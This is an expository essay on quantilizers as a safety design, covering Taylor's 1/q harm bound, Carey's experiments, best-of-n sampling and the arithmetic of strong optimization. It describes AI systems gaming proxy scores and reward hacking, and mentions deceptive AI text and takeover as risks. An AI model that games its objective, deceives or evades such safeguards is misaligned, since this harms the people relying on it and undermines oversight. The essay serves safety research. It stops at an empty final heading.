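# Why transformative outcomes may require strong optimization beyond any plausible base distribution

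## Base distributions, bits of optimization and quantilizers

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that stays close to behaviour people already trust. It takes the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful human, might take, ranks them by how well they seem to serve the goal, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the design in 2015. Taylor also proved a limit on how much more harm such an agent can do, on average, than the trusted source.

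That limit loosens as the agent becomes choosier, which raises doubt about whether quantilizers could ever do anything important. The results people most hope for from advanced AI, such as a major scientific discovery or an act that ends a period of danger, look extremely improbable under ordinary human behaviour. To reach them, an agent might have to be so choosy that the limit no longer ruled much out. The mathematics is short, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

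### Maximizing a flawed score

In Taylor's example, given in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, an agent has the task of making money on the stock market. The owner wants both profit and a working market the next morning, but the agent is scored only on profit. For a weak agent the omission hardly matters, because nearly every way it can make money is an ordinary trade. A stronger agent searches a larger set of plans, which includes betting on a fall in prices and then causing a crash. That plan may well earn more than any honest trade, and if it does, an agent that maximizes expected profit will choose it without any malfunction.

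A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what people really want. Many real systems have exploited the gap between the two, and Carey (2019) collects several cases in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* A program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that greater capability can make this problem worse, because a smarter system is better at finding loopholes.

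Asking an AI for enough instead of the most is an obvious remedy, but it does not rule out extreme plans. Economists and psychologists call this approach satisficing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it for AI, acknowledged the problem. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, which would meet the target. Taylor and colleagues observe that satisficing works only if the system happens to find the easy plans before the extreme ones. A satisficer might also build a maximizer and hand the job over to it, since that is another good way to meet the target. Setting a target score is therefore not enough without also restricting the kinds of action the agent takes.

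### Bits of optimization

Restricting how hard an agent selects requires a way to measure it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed the measure that most of this literature uses. If p is the probability that an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved would have happened without any optimization, the agent has exerted log₂(1/p) bits of optimization. Each bit corresponds to halving the set of possibilities. For example, an agent that gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which takes two halvings, or two bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same eight-outcome example.

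Some larger cases:

| Chance of doing as well without optimization | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 |

The scale is logarithmic, so bits add when the probabilities of independent events multiply. Three independent one-in-a-thousand events, at about 10 bits each, have a joint probability of one in a billion, or about 30 bits. A modest number of bits can therefore represent a very rare outcome. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a one-in-a-million outcome, which would take about a million random attempts to match or beat.

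Yudkowsky's measure depends heavily on which probability distribution the random attempts are drawn from. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters, but far fewer draws from the output of professional playwrights, though nobody knows how many. Yudkowsky also points out that a solution a person finds obvious seems to take no optimization, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. For quantilizers, the starting point is the base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that people trust as reasonably safe, such as the distribution of what a careful human would do in the agent's place.

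### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer draws an action at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that takes the highest-scoring action the base distribution could produce. The fraction q measures probability rather than the number of actions, so an action that is common under the base distribution fills more of the top fraction than a rare one.

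Ten invented actions for the stock-trading agent illustrate the procedure. The base distribution gives the probability that a human trader would take each action, and the proxy score is the action's expected profit in arbitrary units.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy score | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a fall, then trigger a crash | 0.1% | 500 | 1% | 10% |
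| Merger trade found by long research | 1.9% | 60 | 19% | 90% |
| Buy an undervalued small firm | 3% | 40 | 30% | 0 |
| Buy shares in a growing industry | 10% | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 25% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the present holdings | 25% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 15% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a friend's tip | 7% | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble on options | 3% | −30 | 0 | 0 |

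To build the 0.1-quantilizer, we add up base probabilities, starting from the highest-scoring action, until they reach 10%. The first three actions account for 5%, so we include only half of the fourth action's 10% base probability. We then multiply the included probabilities by ten so that they add up to one. The agent's average profit rises from 7.7 under the base distribution to 38.4.

Now suppose that a crash does 2,000 units of damage to everyone else, which the proxy omits, and that the other nine actions do no hidden damage. The human trader causes 2 units of hidden damage on average, because one trader in a thousand causes a crash. The 0.1-quantilizer causes 20 on average, but its profit minus that damage is 18.4, compared with the human's 5.7. The 0.01-quantilizer earns 104 and causes 200 units of damage on average. A maximizer earns 500 and causes 2,000 every time. Taylor hoped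 that some setting between the human and the maximizer would be useful, and in this made-up case the 0.1-quantilizer is.

MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent with the goal of reducing cancer, which could succeed by increasing some other fatal illness so that people die of that first. Almost no human would try this, so the plan has a tiny base probability and a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it, however well it scores. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximizer and delegate the job to it, provided that plan is similarly improbable under the base distribution.

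### The guarantee

In the table, the hidden damage grew by a factor of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, the largest factors possible for those values of q. Taylor proved that if a hidden cost is never negative, its expected value under a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution.

The proof takes a few lines. Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The ratio Q(a)/B(a) is the density ratio: how many times more likely the action is under the agent than under the trusted source. An action wholly inside the cut has Q(a) = B(a)/q. The action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is no more than B(a)/q, and every action below the boundary gets zero. So for every action

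Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, which completes the proof.

The bound holds for all such costs at once, so nobody has to know what c is. It could measure market crashes or something no one has thought of. This is the main attraction of the design, since the costs people forget to write down are the ones that a maximizer runs into. In the special case that matters most for what follows, c(a) is the probability that action a causes some particular catastrophe. If one draw from the base distribution causes the catastrophe with probability d, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most d/q. A q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection to its actions, and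 each further bit doubles the upper bound on harm.

The bound is also tight, because the quantilizer reaches it whenever all the hidden cost falls in the top fraction q, as the crash did in the table. The theorem covers this worst case, but whether real costs are concentrated there is an empirical question.

Taylor's second result is that the q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score of any strategy with the same protection, meaning any strategy whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Under this limit, each action a can receive a probability of at most B(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to one. The q-quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action its maximum, then the next, and so on until no probability is left. Any other allocation leaves a higher-scoring action below its maximum, so moving probability to it from a lower-scoring action would raise the expected score.

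The guarantee depends on the cap on the density ratio. Suppose a strategy gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, and a hidden loss falls on that action alone. The strategy's expected loss is then more than 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the guarantee fails. If the action has zero base probability, the trusted source's record places no limit on the loss it might cause. Carey applies this to methods that choose the single action with the best weighted mix of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. When the actions form a continuum, each individual action has base probability zero, so an agent that settles on one has no bound on its hidden losses. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends partly on choosing its action at random.

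This analysis treats the hidden cost as if an opponent had chosen it, subject only to the condition that the trusted source incurs little of it on average. That assumption is pessimistic but reasonable for an agent that searches hard for high scores. The practical difficulty is the base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues call the main problem with the design. A random draw from the distribution has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to have a good chance of solving the task. For hard tasks, these two requirements are in tension. MIRI also concedes in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes many selections.

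### Hidden benefits

The guarantee covers only costs that are never negative, so it doesn't protect benefits that the proxy fails to record. For example, an agent might imitate a careful doctor, with patients seen per day as its proxy. The doctor normally also reassures patients and notices problems they hadn't mentioned, which the proxy doesn't measure. Selecting the fastest 1% of consultations may remove most of these benefits without the agent doing anything a person would call harmful.

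Carey's framework, the robust reward problem, formalizes this. It consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward U that the agent can see (the proxy), a set of possible implicit rewards I that it cannot see, and a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as the base distribution. True performance is U + I. Without some limit on I, no strategy could guarantee any level of true performance, so Carey assumes that the demonstrations are "k-adequate", meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions as long as the teacher's own behavior shows them.

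Suppose that the implicit reward of an action can never exceed some ceiling c. Carey shows that a q-quantilizer's average true performance is then at least its average proxy score minus

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, there are no hidden benefits and the penalty is k/q, which is Taylor's result. The penalty grows when c is above zero. For example, if 99% of the demonstrated actions carry a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% carry a hidden loss of 199, the average is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1, so the demonstrations look only slightly worse than their score suggests. But if the harmful 1% also have the highest proxy scores, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks from them and loses 199, while the k/q bound would have put the loss at 100 or less. The bound fails because the hidden benefits offset about half of the hidden harm in the average, and the quantilizer selects only the harmful actions. MIRI's announcement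 lists a similar limitation, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

A quantilizer has no guarantee of this sort if hidden rewards have no upper bound. Carey proves that if they also have no lower bound, only exact imitation of the demonstrations keeps such a guarantee. If hidden rewards have a lower bound but no upper bound, either pure imitation or pure maximization gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between does worse than the better of the two.

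The possible loss of hidden benefits does not weaken the bound on catastrophe. The cap on the density ratio holds for every action, whatever its hidden benefits, so an event that the base distribution causes with probability d still has probability at most d/q under the quantilizer. But we can no longer be sure that the agent is worth using overall. This matters little to someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster, though anyone who wants to show that a quantilizer beats the human it copies has to argue that its selection does not remove too many of the benefits nobody wrote down.

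### Carey's experiments

Carey also tried quantilization on three modified video-game and simulation tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must quickly reach a flag on the right-hand hill, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot must stay up and move forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, while the true score penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. Human players supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded runs for the three tasks, respectively. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of those runs, with q from 0.5 down to 0.01, and compared them with an imitator of all the runs and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

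The maximizers gamed the proxy every time. In Hopper, for example, the agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks, but they compared much less well with plain imitation. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than the imitator. In the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse, even in Video Pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

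Carey notes that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one and is trained on samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself. Scarce data probably also contributed to the results, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is fewer than four games, which is too few to learn much from. The experiments are small and old by the standards of machine learning. They support the modest conclusion that selecting from human behaviour avoids some of the failures of maximizing, but they don't establish how much better it performs than copying people.

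### Best-of-n sampling

Few people build quantilizers under that name, but best-of-n sampling, a close relative, is widely used in work on language models. It draws n outputs from a model, scores each with a proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. The base distribution is the model before selection, which researchers call the reference model or reference policy. Best-of-n sampling requires only samples from this distribution, not an explicit description of it.

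Best-of-n has nearly the same safety property as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return a given output only if that output appears in at least one of the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times its base probability. So the density ratio never exceeds n, and a catastrophe with base probability d has probability at most nd. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for best-of-n probabilities, which implies the same bound. In the trading example, the best of ten draws triggers a crash just under 1% of the time and the best of a hundred about 9.5% of the time, close to the 1% and 10% of the matching quantilizers.

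Taking the best of a hundred draws selects less sharply than a quantilizer, because there is a 37% chance that none of the draws falls in the top 1%. The agent then returns a more ordinary output. Drawing a thousand outputs and choosing at random among the ten best approximates a quantilizer more closely.

Papers on language models usually report how far selection has moved a model as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selecting agent's outputs. This average can be small even when the ratio for one rare output is enormous. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact.

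Best-of-n is also vulnerable to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy at the expense of true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces this weakness to reward models that match true quality only on typical samples. However, selection can only find what the base model already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

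Softer selection can help a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot controllers that work from images and written instructions. The method scored 75 candidate actions and drew one at random, with odds that favoured higher scores. The controller completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection, and eight or nine percentage points more with the better settings. Very soft selection lost most of that gain. Harder selection favoured actions whose scores were mistakenly high, while softer selection discarded useful information. No single setting was best on every measure.

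*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) connects more directly to Taylor's design. It proposes a version of best-of-n meant to resist reward hacking, which penalizes departures from the reference model on the suspicion that outputs the model rarely produces are the most likely to exploit the proxy. The best policy under this penalty is the reference model restricted to outputs whose proxy score clears a threshold. If the threshold is set so that a fraction q of the reference model's outputs clear it, this policy is a q-quantilizer.

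## The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that quantilizers cannot safely deliver transformative outcomes, meaning results that change the world's situation on a large scale, has four premises:

1. Under the base distribution, the outcome has a tiny success probability p. A careful human who acts once in the usual way will almost certainly not bring it about.
2. Making the outcome likely takes about log₂(1/p) bits of optimization.
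3. The guarantee weakens by the factor 1/q, which allows a catastrophe with harm probability d to reach probability d/q.
4. At the q needed for success, d/q is too large to exclude catastrophe.

If all four hold, no quantilizer can both be likely to achieve the outcome and have a useful guarantee.

Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical and hold for any base distribution, while premises 1 and 4 are claims about the world. Premise 4 does not follow from the first three. The tiny p in premise 1 does force a tiny q, but d/q also depends on d, which those premises do not fix.

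### The best available bound

The cap on the density ratio applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If one draw from the base distribution succeeds with probability p, a q-quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. Someone who wants success with probability s therefore needs p/q to be at least s, which means

q ≤ p/s.

In bits, the selection must be at least log₂(s/p). If p = 2⁻³⁰, slightly less than one in a billion, and s = 0.5, then q can be at most 2⁻²⁹, which means at least 29 bits of selection. Certain success (s = 1) would take at least 30 bits.

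The harm bound is d/q, and it is lowest when q is as large as possible. Putting q = p/s into it gives

best available harm bound = s × d/p.

The condition q ≤ p/s is necessary for success but not sufficient, because the proxy must also rank the successes at the top. If some failures get the same proxy score as the successes and are three times as common under the base distribution, no choice of q gives better than a one in four chance of success.

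For someone who knows only p and d, no method of selecting actions can guarantee a probability of catastrophe below s × d/p. Suppose each success causes a catastrophe with probability d/p, and failures never do. The base distribution then causes a catastrophe with probability p × d/p = d, as assumed, and any agent that succeeds with probability s, quantilizer or not, causes one with probability s × d/p. Knowing only p and d is not enough to rule this case out. (This assumes d is no larger than p. If d is larger, every success could be a catastrophe.) Carey gives the general form of this result, which goes back to Taylor, that no strategy can guarantee better performance against hidden costs than a quantilizer with the same peak density ratio.

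### Two cases with the same p

Keep p = 2⁻³⁰ and s = 0.5, so that q = 2⁻²⁹ and 1/q is about 537 million.

Suppose first that a careful human causes the catastrophe one time in a million, so d = 10⁻⁶. The bound is then 10⁻⁶ × 537 million, or about 537, which is no constraint because probabilities never exceed 1. The harmful actions have more than 500 times as much base probability as the quantilizer's entire top fraction, so the values of p and d allow them to fill it completely, which would make catastrophe certain.

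If d is instead 10⁻¹², the bound is about 0.0005, or roughly one chance in 1,900. The task is as hard as before and the agent selects just as strongly, but the guarantee is now strong enough to be interesting.

Easier tasks show the same pattern:

| Success probability p | Harm probability d | Largest q for even odds of success | Best harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 2⁻²⁹ | none (537) |
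| 2⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 2⁻²⁹ | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.05% |

The bound depends on the ratio d/p, so a one-in-a-thousand task can have a much worse guarantee than a one-in-a-billion task. A small p therefore does not by itself establish premise 4.

If careful people attempt the task one after another until somebody succeeds, they need 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt causes a catastrophe with probability d, so the expected number of catastrophes along the way is d/p. That is about a thousand catastrophes per success if d = 10⁻⁶, and about one per thousand successes if d = 10⁻¹². At worst, a single action by a quantilizer carries as much risk as that whole series of human attempts. Its guarantee is therefore useful when careful people, given enough attempts, would very probably succeed before causing a catastrophe.

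Someone setting q for a real agent would face two limits. If h is the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, then safety requires q to be at least d/h, while success requires q to be at most p/s. A suitable q exists only if

d/p ≤ h/s.

With h = 1% and s = 0.5, the catastrophe must be at least fifty times rarer than success under the base distribution. This is a margin of 5.6 bits, whether success is a one-in-a-thousand outcome or a one-in-a-billion one. When d = 10⁻¹², q can be anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰ and about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. When d = 10⁻⁶, safety requires a q more than 50,000 times larger than success allows.

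### Knowing that d is small enough

The size of p does matter in practice, because somebody has to know d. With the same 1% limit and p = 2⁻³⁰, d can be no more than about one in 54 billion. Establishing that with 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 160 billion independent draws from the base distribution without a catastrophe. For a one-in-a-thousand task, it would take about 150,000 draws, which is at least conceivable.

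Small errors in the base distribution also matter at this scale. In practice the quantilizer would probably select from a trained imitation of human behaviour, which might give harmful actions slightly more probability than humans do. An excess of one in a billion would be undetectable in ordinary use, but at q = 2⁻²⁹ it adds 54 percentage points to the harm bound.

Premise 4 has a weaker version that is easier to defend. Even if d/p is small, people may be unable to establish this for very improbable outcomes, and a guarantee that depends on an unknown d is weak. The best answer would be an argument about d that does not rely on counting. For example, a person writing a mathematical proof on paper has few ways to cause a disaster, and we can see this without watching billions of proofs. It is hard to see what argument would establish odds of one in 54 billion for an agent that acts freely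 in the world.

### The bound and the actual risk

A system may be safe even if its guarantee is empty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. Now suppose the heap holds a billion apples and the agent picks at random from the two that look best. The chance of getting the rotten apple is still one in a billion if rot has no effect on looks, but it is one in two if rot makes an apple shine enough to be one of those two. The guarantee has to allow for the second case, whether or not rot actually has that effect.

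The same distinction can be made exact for a quantilizer with a perfect success test, meaning a proxy that ranks every success above every failure. Set q = p. The top fraction then contains all the successes and nothing else, so the agent draws from the base distribution restricted to successes. Its actual risk is

P(catastrophe | success),

the base probability of harm given success. This equals the probability that a single human draw is both a success and a catastrophe, divided by p. The bound d/p replaces that joint probability with d, as though every catastrophe were also a success.

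For d = 10⁻⁶ and p = 2⁻³⁰, the bound at q = p is over a thousand, so the actual risk could be almost anything. If catastrophe is as common among successes as among failures, the risk is one in a million, the same as for the human. If one success in ten involves a catastrophe, the risk is 10%. Those harmful successes would be less than a ten-thousandth of the catastrophes that humans cause, so d would be almost the same without them. With the same p and d = 10⁻¹², the risk is at most about 0.1% however harm and success are related, because the overlap between them cannot be larger than d.

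The actual risk therefore depends on how people succeed in the rare cases when they do. For some goals, we have an obvious reason to expect harm to accompany success. An extraordinary trading profit may require moving the whole market, and an agent with the power to do that can also crash it. The connection is much weaker for a correct answer to a well-defined technical question.

Tests at mild levels of selection give limited evidence about stronger selection. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people want once someone optimizes for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways this can happen, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The first is selection favouring lucky errors in the measure, and the last is another agent deliberately manipulating it. *Embedded Agency* notes that the last kind is especially hard to observe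 when optimization is weak. A quantilizer that behaves well at 7 bits could therefore fail in a different way at 29.

### Falling short of the goal

An agent with a fixed, cautious q avoids this danger but is unlikely to achieve anything improbable. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise a success probability of 2⁻³⁰ to at most about one in 11 million. Arbital's *Mild optimization* discusses AI systems that do a task adequately and then stop, such as one that paints one car pink without trying to perfect the result. It suggests that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would tend to choose policies that fall short of them. Impact measures, which penalize changing the world too much, may have the same problem if good long-run outcomes count as large changes.

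Arbital's quantilizer differs somewhat from Taylor's because it ranks outcomes relative to what would follow from a "null action". Arbital also describes the design in terms of an adversary who can make improbable outcomes as bad as it likes, provided that the null action still looks acceptable on average. This is another way to understand the ratio d/p. The adversary can spoil outcomes with a total base probability of up to d, so it can spoil every success if the successes together have a base probability of no more than d. A quantilizer built to withstand such an adversary will avoid narrowing the future to a small set of outcomes, even when that set looks excellent.

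The Arbital remark also raises a problem with the baseline. If good long-run outcomes are improbable given the status quo, the base probability of long-run catastrophe is probably high. The guarantee then offers little protection against such a catastrophe, even for q = 1, because the agent only matches the baseline. It can still limit new harm from the agent, such as a disaster within the next year, if the baseline rarely causes that harm.

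### Jermyn's trade-off between power and safety

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn 2022) applies the trade-off to language models. The base distribution is a model trained on human text and prompted to say how a good person would carry out some task. A single sample from this model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry problems, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Selecting the best of many samples makes the system more powerful but also takes it further from the behaviour that people trusted.

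Jermyn also suggests why harm and success might go together. Suppose the task calls for outstanding work in biology. Selection may find the work of a realistic biologist on the best day of their career, which seems fairly harmless. It may also find the work of a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, whose inventions could have worse side effects, such as making engineered pandemics easier. Or it may find the kind of text a deceptive AI would write while posing as a biologist. All three might score highly as biology. If deceptive text makes up a larger share of the excellent answers than of the ordinary ones, the risk given success is higher than d, and harder selection is more dangerous.

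Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. This is correct as a statement about the guarantee, but two small probabilities can differ greatly. If the underlying model is ten thousand times less likely to produce a takeover than a solution to the chemistry problem, a quantilizer with a 50% chance of solving the problem has at most a 0.005% chance of taking over. If the two are equally likely, the bound is 50%. The example supports premises 1 and 3 but leaves premise 4 open, because Jermyn estimates neither probability.

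The post's second objection is that quantilizing by brute force takes about 1/q samples to provide only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so 29 bits would require generating and scoring about 537 million answers. Jermyn thought this would probably compete poorly with training a larger model for longer. The objection is independent of safety and applies only to selection by generating and ranking whole answers.

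One commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate anyone, in cases where the training distribution is safe and success does not require hard filtering. The commenter thus accepts the arithmetic but limits the design to tasks with a moderate p. The commenter also expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution is itself unsafe, which in the terms used here means a large d. That worry seems right for models trained on text from the whole internet, and a large d is a problem even under mild selection.

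Taylor hoped to soften the trade-off with a variant called targeted-impact quantilization. According to MIRI, the variant would require the agent to have low impact in a specified domain, but not overall, so that the benefits might grow faster than the harms. Jermyn could not follow the argument for it and thought it led to the same selection procedure as before. By the derivation above, nothing beats s × d/p given only p and d, so any improvement would require further knowledge about where harm can occur. For example, an engineer might know that an agent's answers can affect the world only through a report that chemists will check.

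### Carey's conditions for a pivotal task

A pivotal act is a deliberate act that ends the period in which some actor could destroy the world with AI. In 2019, Carey considered whether a quantilizer could perform a task this important, and set out four conditions.

The first is that doing better than the human demonstrator by some small factor 1/q must be enough. This contradicts premise 1, at least for the most improbable outcomes. At q = 2⁻²⁹, the factor is about 537 million.

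Humans must also convey everything important, either in the explicit goal or through their demonstrations, because the guarantee only limits the loss to a multiple of the average hidden loss in the demonstrations.

Another condition is that the AI must not make enormous hidden benefits rarer. Carey doubted that this holds for general, autonomous tasks, where an action can have complicated effects with no clear limits in either direction. Only imitation keeps its guarantee for such tasks. Carey took some consolation in imitation being safe, since projects that imitate human reasoning could go ahead, but expected them to make thinking faster rather than better.

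Finally, the proxy score has to rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The success-or-failure case makes this precise. Let success be worth b and catastrophe cost L, and ignore everything else. With a perfect success test, the guaranteed value for q ≥ p is

(pb − dL)/q,

as long as d/q is no more than 1. If pb is larger than dL, the guarantee improves as q falls, until q = p. Below that point every draw already succeeds, so further selection only weakens the harm bound. If dL is larger, selection makes the guarantee worse from the start. For p = 2⁻³⁰ and d = 10⁻¹², selection is worthwhile when success is worth more than about a thousandth of what the catastrophe would cost. For d = 10⁻⁶ the harm bound at q = p is empty, and the guaranteed value is b − L, which is positive only if success would be worth a certain catastrophe.

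Carey thought it would be good if some realistic and potentially pivotal task met these conditions, but that experiments were needed to settle whether one did. Carey's own experiments could not settle this because they stopped at 6.6 bits of selection and success in them was not a rare event of this kind.

### Where the replies attack the argument

The reply that breakthroughs consist of ordinary steps is an objection to premise 1. A whole discovery may be extremely improbable as a single draw even though competent researchers take each step fairly often. If an agent selects one step at a time, premise 3 also needs re-examining, because the harm bound then has to cover the whole series of selections.

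Conditioning means restricting a generative model to cases where some statement holds, for example with a prompt, and sampling from those cases. Its defenders also reject premise 1, since a model conditioned on excellent work may often produce excellent work. But conditioning changes the base distribution, so d may change along with p. The guarantee improves only if conditioning raises p by a larger factor than it raises d.

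People who think the danger comes from the proxy can accept premises 1 to 3, and even premise 4, but they deny that an empty guarantee implies a high risk. If a verifier can reliably check whether a proposed solution is correct, the relevant quantity is the risk given success, which may be tiny however strong the selection is.

Those who think that great benefit needs no pivotal act dispute the choice of outcome in premise 1. They argue that many valuable results have a moderate p, and that an agent can reach them with a q that leaves the guarantee largely intact.

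Premise 2 follows by definition once p has a value. Assigning p a value is harder, because the probability of an outcome depends on what counts as one draw and on whose behaviour the base distribution describes.

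## What it means for an outcome to be improbable

The success probability p depends on the outcome, but also on who acts, for how long, with what resources, and on what counts as a single draw. Premise 1 treats p as if it depended on the outcome alone. The same discovery can take 31 bits of optimization or almost none, depending on how these other factors are specified.

### Exact texts and events

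Almost anything a person does is astronomically improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Prose is the easiest case to quantify because researchers have estimated its entropy, the average number of bits of surprise in each new character for a reader who knows the text so far. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to estimate 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. A token is three or four characters, so this agrees with Claude Shannon's classic estimate of about one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives a lower figure of 0.77 bits for human prose, using a method that starts with no knowledge of English. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), a model that has already learned the language is the more relevant gauge, which favours the one-bit estimate.

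An English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so at about one bit per character it carries about six bits. A page of 500 words carries about 3,000 bits, so any particular page of ordinary prose has a probability of around 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁹⁰³. At 0.77 bits per character, the probability would be around one in 10⁶⁹⁵, which is still too small to expect that page to occur by chance.

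An editor who asks a good writer for a page about tides will probably get a usable one, even though any particular page is extremely improbable. Suppose that each page the writer might produce has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and that half of the writer's attempts are competent. There are then roughly 2²⁹⁹⁹ competent pages, so getting any one of them takes only one bit of optimization, whereas getting a specific page takes about 3,000.

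Premise 1 is about events of this second kind. "Somebody finds a cure for this disease" covers every drug that would work and every route to it. If p is small only because one success is described too exactly, it doesn't support the premise. Nobody else would have written *On the Origin of Species* word for word, but Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea of natural selection independently. The premise depends on the total probability of all outcomes that would have served equally well, which is hard to estimate because we know only of the successes that happened.

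The same distinction affects the harm bound. Carey suggests modelling a language model that continues a prompt as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would write that prompt. By the definition of conditional probability, a prompt of probability q can make a continuation at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. A twenty-word prompt has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁰, so 1/q is about 10³⁶, and Carey calls any such guarantee very weak. But if the model responds in the same way to every rewording of the request, the relevant q is the probability that a person makes the request in any words, which could be many orders of magnitude larger. Someone who doesn't know how the model treats rewordings can only use Carey's figure.

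### Whose behaviour

MIRI warned that quantilization depends strongly on how people specify the base distribution. If the base distribution for a humanoid robot is random motor commands, the robot will almost always end up twitching on the floor, so making coffee is an extraordinarily improbable outcome. But making coffee takes only one bit of optimization if the base distribution comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time.

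A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* noted that two problems can differ greatly in difficulty even when a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Finding the number that gives a required total when added to another takes one subtraction, but no efficient general method is known for finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. Both problems can be chosen so that a random 30-bit guess has a 2⁻³⁰ chance of being right. A tiny probability under random guessing is therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond people.

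It also matters whether we draw from average people or from experts. Suppose that among a million scientists, a hundred each have a one in a thousand chance per year of making some discovery, and the rest have none. A scientist drawn at random from the million succeeds with probability 10⁻⁷ a year, which is 23.3 bits of improbability. For a scientist drawn from the hundred, the figure is only 10 bits. The other 13.3 bits come from choosing the right people. If the evidence of safety concerns the scientists as a whole, that choice is a form of selection, and it can make harm up to 10,000 times as likely. We can rule out this added risk only if we have separate grounds for trusting those hundred.

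Using a language model as the base distribution brings further complications. Jermyn notes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a prompt asking for a good person's answer may produce the answer of someone who only thinks they are good. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, adds that language models learn from a lot of fiction, which skews their predictions of what people would do on some topics.

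A model could also be too accurate. If it predicted one person in one exact situation perfectly, it would give nearly all the probability to a single action, and p would be close to either zero or one. To get a useful spread, the designers could vary the situation slightly, for example by changing the room's temperature or the order of options in a list. But p would then depend on how much variation they chose to allow.

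### One discovery, six probabilities

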